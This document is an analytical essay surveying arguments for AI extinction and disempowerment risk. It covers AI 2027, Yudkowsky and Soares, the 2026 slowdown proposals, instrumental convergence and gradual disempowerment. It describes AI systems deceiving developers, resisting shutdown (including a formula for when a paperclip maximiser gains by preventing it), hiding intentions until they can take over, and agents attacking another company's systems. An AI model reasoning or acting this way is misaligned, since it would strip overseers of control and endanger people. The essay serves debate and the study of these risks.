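Two publications in 2025 changed the form of the warning. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which narrates the next few years month by month and offers a choice of two endings, one of them fatal to humanity. Readers could check this scenario against events, which they could not do with a one-sentence statement, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues accepted the risk of being publicly wrong. Many readers took the year in the title as a firm prediction, but the group had meant it as the most likely year, and several of them expected things to take longer. The scenario reached people in power, including US Vice President JD Vance, who read it.

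*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came out in September 2025. Yudkowsky had spent twenty years writing mostly for specialists and websites, but this book came from a commercial publisher, was full of parables, and was meant for people who had never heard of alignment. It predicted that everyone would die if superintelligence were built, but did not say when, whereas *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's group, had given dates and left the outcome open. Yudkowsky and Soares also called on governments to ban the technology by treaty, which the signers of 2023 had not done.

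A month later the Future of Life Institute and hundreds of public figures, including five Nobel laureates and former national security officials, also called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. When the institute asked for a pause in 2023, it had not made public support a condition.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

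By early 2026, a long warning about AI from the head of a leading laboratory surprised no one. In January, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a 20,000-word essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

In July the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the proposal, which had six authors, called for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would move slowly and in the open. The companies would share everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo admitted that his audience would probably not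 listen, but he thought it was still worth recommending what would actually be good.

That month, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Calls for a slowdown then came increasingly from inside the laboratories. Employees had titled an open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and the phrase soon became the campaign's slogan.

On 9 September Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, didn't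 deny this. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, though he considered the risk from existing models low, and said the company was trying its best. Coxon's account is good evidence of what his colleagues believed and how fast they worked, but it doesn't settle whether they were right.

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but maintained that Anthropic was a "more responsible player", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*. His own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), came three days after the resignation. He begins with his hopes for AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His reasons for slowing down were that AI had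 begun to speed up the building of better AI and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
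2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models in an extra year or two. This is a good reason for technical researchers to prefer a late slowdown, but it means waiting until the models are nearly dangerous. He also wanted the extra time for public deliberation, and the pause requested in the 2023 letter would have provided that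 just as well.

Altman agreed within hours and promised to match the first step. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

### The replies from Washington

President Trump refused the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters in Ireland (KNBA, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He said "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen, and then wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that China would overtake America if Congress rushed to regulate. Garekar judged that serious legislation was unlikely before a major incident (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

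Concern about China is a reason to want an agreement that binds both countries, which Amodei had proposed. It is a poor reason to ignore the danger, because a country gains nothing from winning the race if it then loses control of the machines. Trump avoided this difficulty by denying that the danger was real.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote in a sharper reply that if the unreleased models were that frightening, the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they really feared lawsuits. The companies usually answer that a firm that stops alone gives the lead to the others. That answer is weaker when three of the largest rivals have just publicly agreed with one another, though American competition law may limit what they can promise each other.

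Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, complained from the left that the plan was too timid. NDTV Profit's *'Whoever Wins AI Wins'* reports his objection that a driver racing towards a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal".

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal safeguards and outside auditors. But at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he called AI "almost completely good" and, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, rejected any "robust" regulation. A day later he announced that he and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but gave no specifics, as Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) noted. On 3 December his officials met the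 companies and set deadlines for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

### The companies' proposals of 30 November

Anthropic went public in November. It had warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and protesters gathered at the company on the day trading began. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted it to go slowly enough to be steered. He called for a law that would let regulators block dangerous models and make companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de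 Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period. These delays are a real disadvantage for a company in a race, and they partly answer Sacks, but they are short. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. In September he had hoped for extra years, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year.

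Sacks called the proposed law regulatory capture, meaning that a large company was using regulation to shut out smaller ones. *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews, reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the law would also cover start-ups that merely adapt a smaller model. If Sacks has the number right, this is a strong objection to the threshold, but Congress could fix the problem by raising it. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, instead criticised Amodei for being too willing to press ahead. He thought that Amodei had asserted, rather than argued, that careful work could make the risks very small, and that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and leading others to do the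 same.

OpenAI published its own essay that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman treat human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people. They think that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if nobody understood it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would require a company to prove its safeguards before its models passed each of a series of thresholds, based partly on how well a model predicts text. Altman wrote, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more", and OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control.

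Altman is hard to call either a doomer or an optimist. He signed the extinction statement and runs one of the companies racing to build the technology. In *Our principles* (April 2026), he wrote of flourishing that is "currently difficult to imagine" but warned that it was "not guaranteed". Amodei has the same mixture of views, as did Yudkowsky's institute in its early years. In late 2026, people who expected superintelligence disagreed mostly about how fast to go, who should decide, and whether humans would still be in charge afterwards.

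In November the last of these questions acquired a name, "handoverism", meaning the idea of eventually passing power to AI. Critics accused Anthropic of planning this, and Amodei replied at length. Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that he thought the company had no plan at all, and that people who couldn't see how to avoid a handover should perhaps not build such machines. He had noted in *AI #195* that Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI policy and stood on the other side of the old divide, also opposed handing the future to AI.

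## The case that superhuman AI would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die. The leaders of their Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act soon, according to MIRI's *The Problem*, an online statement of the same case. The argument comes down to six steps:

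1. AI will come to exceed people at planning and at carrying out plans.
2. Greater ability will not by itself give an AI good aims.
3. Training selects for conduct, and nobody chooses the aims that develop behind it.
4. Almost any aim gives an AI reason to keep running, gather resources and stop people from interfering.
5. In a conflict, the more capable side wins.
6. There is no second attempt, because the first failure kills everyone.

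If each step independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 53%. For that chance to reach 90%, each step would need a probability of about 98%. Yudkowsky distrusts calculations of this kind because the steps support one another and people who split a claim into many parts tend to give each part too low a probability. Even so, anyone who shares MIRI's confidence has to be very sure of every step.

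### Ability and aims

The first step requires that machine ability doesn't level off near that of the best humans. MIRI points to the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, overtook every human player in three days without studying any human games. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding processors to a computer is easier than enlarging the human brain, whose size is limited by the birth canal. Good's intelligence explosion would increase the machines' lead, but the argument needs only that they end up far ahead. Go is a favourable example, though, because its rules never change and a program can practise against itself millions of times, which isn't possible for a task like running a country.

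Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires the AI to have aims. In MIRI's sense, an AI has an aim if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to one particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has an aim in this sense, because if an opponent blocks one plan it finds another. MIRI thinks long projects in an unpredictable world require the same persistence, and AI companies want machines that can finish long projects. But Stockfish never resists being switched off, because its calculations cover only the board. A dangerous AI would have to be just as persistent and also take into account the people who could switch it off.

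In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a mind far more intelligent than ours would not necessarily be wiser, though many people expect it to be. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can vary separately from final goals, meaning only what an agent pursues for its own sake. He allowed some exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal.

*Orthogonality*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, supports the thesis with an example about tiny titanium cubes. Someone who has to sell such cubes to feed a family will keep making them even if cubes are boring. The reasoning this person uses to make as many cubes as possible could also exist in another mind, where it controls the actions directly. That second mind could get full marks in an ethics exam and still keep making cubes.

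For this to be right, an agent must be able to understand what is good without being moved to do it. Some philosophers deny that, and so, in effect, did Yudkowsky when he founded his institute. The cubes are a good argument against them, but they support only the claim that bad aims are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers who go from there to the much stronger claim that intelligence and motives have almost nothing to do with each other, so that alignment is very unlikely to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this mistake on their website, where they say that nothing follows from the thesis about how hard it is to build an AI with a given aim. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that the possible designs include kind AIs too. The claim that bad aims are likely must therefore be based on how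 people train AI.

### What training leaves behind

Engineers build a modern AI as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent nudges each number in whatever direction improves the network's output. Because engineers don't write the AI's aims into it, MIRI describes such systems as grown rather than designed. The procedure responds only to what the network does, so two networks with different aims could both pass every check and behave differently only in situations that training never covered.

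Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it gave people a taste for sugar and fat rather than a desire to spread their genes. That taste led them to good food until they learned to manufacture junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with preferences that are similarly "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Researchers divide the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to carry out in full, and inner alignment, which means getting a chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem.

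The third step holds only if aims that produce good conduct in training usually produce terrible conduct once the AI has great power, and if developers can't notice and fix this in time. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who have a stake in the answer as founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject the comparison with evolution. They point out that natural selection can alter only the genome, which contains nothing of what a brain later learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like a person's own learning. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too.

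Given this objection, the evolutionary comparison is too weak to support the phrase "vanishingly unlikely". But the comparison with a child has a similar weakness, because a child starts with a human brain already disposed to care what other people think. A network starts with random numbers, though it then learns from an enormous amount of human writing. We can't infer from either comparison what a superintelligence would aim at. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. I think the difficulty of alignment is the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

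### Why almost any aim would be dangerous

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) cites him to support its warning that superintelligent agents would, by default, have incentives to take resources that people now use. Bostrom's 2012 paper uses the name "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that almost any intelligent agent has reason to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, compares this to driving, since people with different destinations nearly all have to stop for fuel.

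Take Bostrom's paperclip machine, whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, and their bodies, farms and cities contain material for paperclips. The machine therefore gains by disabling them, though it bears them no ill will. In symbols, it gains by preventing a shutdown whenever

p × (V_on − V_off) > c

where p is the chance that people switch it off, V_on and V_off are the numbers of paperclips it expects with and without further running time, and c is the number it gives up by resisting. Suppose it expects a trillion paperclips if it keeps running and a million if people switch it off, and the chance of a shutdown is 1%. Removing that small chance is worth about ten billion paperclips.

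The same formula shows how a system could lack a motive to resist shutdown. If its aim concerns only this afternoon's work, or if it counts obeying a shutdown order as success, V_on and V_off are about equal and it gains nothing by resisting. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) state in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophe, that dangerous power-seeking is likely only under certain assumptions. *Instrumental convergence without agency* identifies two, Omohundro's that the AI maximises some quantity over the future and Bostrom's that it chooses effective means to its ends. The fourth step therefore needs a machine that consistently pursues aims about the distant future and never has enough.

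Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't yet make a superintelligence even obey an order, as the paperclip machine does. They expect it to have a vast number of strange preferences that nobody asked for, some of which no amount of resources would satisfy. They also think the main threat people would pose to it is that they could build a second superintelligence, which would compete with it for everything. It would then have reason to act before a rival appeared.

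A superintelligence with the resources of many stars could leave the Earth to people while giving up almost none of them. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this objection through a dialogue between two birds who think a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. One is sure that rich aliens would spend a tiny fraction of their wealth on correct nests. The other answers that the aliens would not care about correct nests at all. This answer works for AI only if the machine has no concern for people whatsoever. An AI trained on human writing might care about people slightly, and with such vast resources, that might be enough for it to keep them alive, perhaps without any power to build a rival.

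### One contest, with no rematch

Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a beginner, even without knowing which moves it will make. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as predictable that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. This would require it to turn its superior intelligence into physical power and overcome humanity's head start. That head start is large, because people begin with all the factories, power stations and weapons. In chess, a strong player who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the machine would hide its intentions until it no longer depended on people, so there would be no open conflict while the head start still mattered.

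The last step is what Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between before and after. Before the gap, engineers can test their methods on an AI too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but the methods must already work once an AI could succeed if it tried. Barnett and colleagues deny that such a sharp line exists. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which cannot take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend a long time at such intermediate levels while people find and fix their faults. OpenAI made its models far more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered with a story about captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once fully grown, however slowly they grow.

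Slow growth helps only if the faults appear early, and an AI that could recognise a test might hide them by behaving well until it no longer had to. Before an AI could deceive people well, it would probably go through a period of trying and doing it badly, and MIRI itself cites early models that did so. This suggests that people would get some warning. MIRI replies that observers dismiss such attempts because they are clumsy.

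### *AI 2027*'s race ending

The best-known detailed scenario of such a catastrophe is the fatal ending of *AI 2027*, which follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company racing a Chinese rival. The table separates the events that the case for extinction depends on from those that only add detail to the story.

| When | What happens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | China steals one of OpenBrain's models | Illustration: it gives the company a reason to hurry |
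| Mid-2027 | AIs do most of OpenBrain's research, which now moves ten times as fast | Carries the argument: AI overtakes people |
| Autumn 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman researcher with aims nobody intended, lies about work that could expose it | Carries the argument: training has produced the wrong aims, and the AI protects them |
| Autumn 2027 | The lie leaks, but the people in charge press on because China is only months behind | The decision to press on carries the argument; the rivalry is one possible motive |
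| Late 2027 | Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 | Carries the argument: people lose the chance to correct the aims |
| 2028 to 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace that serves the AIs | Illustration |
| By 2030 | Robots run an economy that no longer needs people | Carries the argument: the AI can do without humanity |
| 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and rebuilds the Earth to suit its own aims | The killing carries the argument; the weapon and the rebuilding are illustration |

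Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the same deaths even if there were no race and a single company took its time building superintelligence by the same methods. They also expect a superintelligence to prefer quick plans, which leave less time for something to go wrong. The AI in the scenario instead waits more than two years for its robots, but neither difference changes the conclusion.

*AI 2027* makes a modest claim about its dates. Kokotajlo and his colleagues aimed at "predictive accuracy", but they called the story one of many possible futures and hoped it would not happen. They thought it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. They say they wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, with no ending in mind. This helps keep a story coherent but doesn't make it probable, because each added event might not happen. If 2027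 passes without anything like Agent-4, the dates will have been wrong, but that won't weaken the argument about AI's aims.

### Whether anyone could test the claim

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone has to get such a story right. Their comparison with chess implies that the result can be clear even when the moves aren't. *The Problem* (2025) adds that not knowing the details is no reason for optimism, because most of the goals a superintelligence might have, and most of the worlds it might try to create, would leave no room for human life. On this view, good and bad outcomes aren't equally likely just because nobody can describe them. That logic is correct, but training doesn't pick goals at random from all the possible ones, so we can't learn much about which goals it will produce by counting the possibilities.

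In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues compared Yudkowsky and Soares's approach to theology, objecting that a theory can't be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day and, they wrote, rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They accused Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining this good behaviour away as role-play. By that reasoning, they said, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists real misconduct, including blackmail, cheating and antisemitic outbursts, as signs of "alien drives", but Barnett and colleagues answered that all of it is recognisably human.

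Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* had answered the general form of this objection in March 2024, with a dialogue about a fraudulent investment fund. Every investor who has withdrawn money so far has received 144% of their investment after two years. The fund's spokesman says that expecting the same return next time is empirical, while suspecting fraud is mere theory. But an honest fund and a fraud that is still attracting victims would both have paid out, so past payouts can't show which one this is. Not knowing when the fund will collapse doesn't discredit the suspicion either. In the same way, not knowing at which second a person running blindly towards a cliff will fall doesn't make it more scientific to predict that he will fly.

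Yudkowsky also says that a theory does not deserve more belief just because it is easier to refute. Suppose one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads. A single toss can refute only the second theory, but that is no reason to assume that a coin found in the street always lands heads.

The two sides disagree about how likely today's well-behaved chatbots would be if AI were going to turn deadly. Evidence changes the odds between two theories only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose good behaviour so far was 95% likely if AI will turn out safe, and 90% likely if it will turn deadly. Someone who began by thinking the two outcomes equally probable should lower the chance of the deadly one only from 50% to 49%. If the 90% were instead 30%, the chance should fall to 24%. Barnett and colleagues think dangerous aims would probably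 have shown by now. Yudkowsky thinks early models were too weak to have dangerous plans and that later ones will be able to hide them.

I think Yudkowsky's reply shows that the charge of untestability is not a good reason to dismiss his theory, but the reply gives no positive reason to believe it. An auditor could settle the question about the fund by inspecting its accounts, and researchers could do something similar if they learned to read an AI's aims from its inner workings. His theory also implies that AIs that can plan but are still bad at concealment should sometimes give themselves away. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face eight months after Barnett and colleagues wrote, which at least shows that people can catch AIs doing serious harm nobody asked for.

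### The policy they infer

If all six steps hold, slowing AI development only postpones the deaths, unless researchers use the time to solve alignment. MIRI said in 2024 that its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable models) worldwide. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, by authors who say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

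Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out a fuller version for MIRI. The United States and China would begin it and other countries would join. They would halt work towards superintelligence until it could proceed without the risk of catastrophe, and people could go on using today's safe applications. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the main rules:

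- Inspectors would monitor any training run above 10²² calculations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵, over ten times the limit.
- Owners of more than 16 top-grade AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored buildings, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory.
- Governments would ban or control research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train, because better methods would otherwise defeat the limits on computing.
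- Members could answer a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities concerned.

The plan is more practical than it sounds, because a handful of companies design and manufacture nearly all advanced chips. Enforcing it against its two founders, the United States and China, would be much harder. They would at first be the only members of the governing council, which would act by unanimous consent, so each could apparently block a ruling against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and, in the end, on force against a nuclear power. MIRI argues that states that understood the danger might attack one another's laboratories even without the plan, and that inspections and a procedure for disputes would give them an alternative.

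Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. MIRI replies that the same is true of many policies until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. It suggests that the two countries first jointly promise not to use AI for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other before major training runs, and negotiate binding limits while jointly testing ways to verify compliance.

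## The case that people would survive but lose control

To kill everyone, an AI would have to plan against people and win. But people could also lose control of their future without anyone planning it, by handing one job after another to machines that do it better. Most people might live through the change, and many might get richer, but they would no longer decide what happens to them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to get their influence back. Letting machines make decisions does not count as permanent disempowerment if people can still replace the machines.

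Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that a group of people might use AI to seize power from everyone else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises his three mechanisms for how AIs themselves could end up in charge. In domination, AIs actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, AIs undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AIs play the key role in deciding humanity's future, though people might still be comfortable and free in their daily lives.

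Some researchers think a slow loss of control is more likely than a sudden coup. Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that sudden disempowerment was unlikely, and that machine learning would instead make society better at pursuing whatever it can measure. In 2024, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put the chance of a gradual handover at 50%, but he expected it to end in extinction through pollution, exhausted resources or war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues cite both men in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) but don't say which route is more likely. They also think a slow loss of control could end in extinction.

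### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately make them do so, for instance by voting and going on strike, and partly because these systems can't run without people. The second cause is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

Farmers, shippers and baristas provide a cup of coffee because the customer has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks but left the thinking to people, who still had to know which sums to give a calculator. AI may be able to do both the tasks and the thinking, and a firm that insisted on human decisions would then lose to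 faster rivals.

People might keep their jobs for a while and still lose influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people working with AIs. If the people in those teams mostly pass on what the AI produces, human values could stop influencing important work.

People may not get much warning from wages either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. Even afterwards, people might live well on investments or government payments. Suppose people now spend 70 of an economy's 100 units, and the economy grows twentyfold while their share falls to 7%. They would spend 140 units, twice as much as before, but the other 1,860 would go to purposes they hadn't chosen.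 Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though entertainment costs almost nothing.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also listen less. It could also automate its police and army, replacing the soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AIs which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and remains one, though Norwegians also kept their jobs and went on paying taxes.

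Ideas have also depended on people to create and spread them. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, which limits the harm it can do. That limit would disappear if AIs could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

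### How the three failures reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend on the state's goodwill just when the state had stopped depending on their taxes. They add that if the state also protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct power would make the state more vulnerable to AI's effects on the culture.

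Meanwhile the companies that profit from replacing people would have more money to spend on lobbying and advertising, which the tobacco industry used for decades to influence both law and public attitudes. None of this requires an AI to disobey anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each system with its user isn't enough. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* criticizes experts for often accepting the economic part of the argument, then retreating into its technical details instead of considering what would happen to states and culture.

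The argument is most open to doubt where it assumes obedient AIs, because people could ask such AIs for help with this problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests, but they worry that a company or country that used its AIs to restrain itself could lose to a competitor that didn't. People's control would then depend on their ability to make and enforce agreements with rivals, which good AI advisers might make easier.

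### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. One is a decisive risk, the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her examples include one from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine takes over the Earth's resources to prove a famous mathematical conjecture, much as Bostrom's calculating device does.

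An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger makes society collapse. Kasirzadeh sets her example in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fakes are so common that public debate has almost broken down. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments can't coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation collapses.

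This scenario ends in the collapse of civilisation, while the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* could look like an economic boom. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might be worldwide, but not why it would be permanent, and economies recovered from the pandemic. Grey and Segerie cite researchers who consider an unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely improbable.

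Her practical advice still holds despite this objection. Regulators who watch only for a rogue superintelligence could miss several smaller problems that are making one another worse. She wants oversight bodies in different sectors to share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would also keep central control over the most advanced AI.

### Permanent lock-in

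A slow loss of control could become permanent through lock-in, which means that some feature of the world will very probably last for an extremely long time. *What is lock in* quotes a stricter definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, which uses Bostrom's term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. Under Riedel's definition, values are locked in if an AI-based singleton has them and they never change.

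Tyrannies have usually been vulnerable over time because tyrants die, their heirs want different things and their soldiers sometimes change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could remove some of these weaknesses. A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. It could also make commitments that nobody could revoke, such as a promise to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction. A world government with these tools would have no foreign rivals to bring it down.

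Such a regime could grow out of a democracy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if the United States won a race to superintelligence, whoever controlled the system would have overwhelming power at home and abroad, and liberal democracy would probably not survive. Values could also become fixed without a dictator, if people with good intentions built their present beliefs into the machines that run everything.

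Making values last this long may be hard. AIs help to build their successors, so, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains, each generation would have to refuse to build a successor without the same guarantees. Developers can't yet steer even one generation reliably. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the regime's values, the values would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred handovers. A regime could avoid this by never upgrading its stored model, but any rival that kept upgrading would overtake it. Permanent rule therefore seems to require either almost perfect copying of values or a world without rivals. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a blog post defending the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, calls the case for this "pretty hand-wavy".

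### Why losing control in comfort would count

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people who can no longer direct resources towards their own ends have lost an enormous part of humanity's potential, even if they live as well as people do today. It therefore classes even its milder outcomes, which include lower crime, better public services and growing wealth, with extinction. The argument doesn't depend on a locked-in ruler being cruel or on people finding a life of plenty empty. If the expected value of the future fell from 100 to 5 because people stayed comfortable but powerless and life on Earth could never improve, the loss would be 95% as large as the loss from extinction.

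People also need control so that they can correct their moral mistakes. In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world, and many respectable people defended it. If someone had locked in the values of that year, later generations could not have abolished slavery. Grey and Segerie list locking in today's values as a risk of AI because it would stop moral progress in the same way.

These reasons won't persuade everyone. People who take a person-affecting view and expect long, pleasant lives under the machines may feel they have lost little. They might even be better off if the machines governed more wisely than humans do. But they would have to rely on the machines to keep governing well, because nobody could remove the machines if they stopped.

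### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He looks for the social mechanisms that would carry people from one stage to the next, and finds that both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* include only feedback that makes matters worse, and none that would slow or reverse the process.

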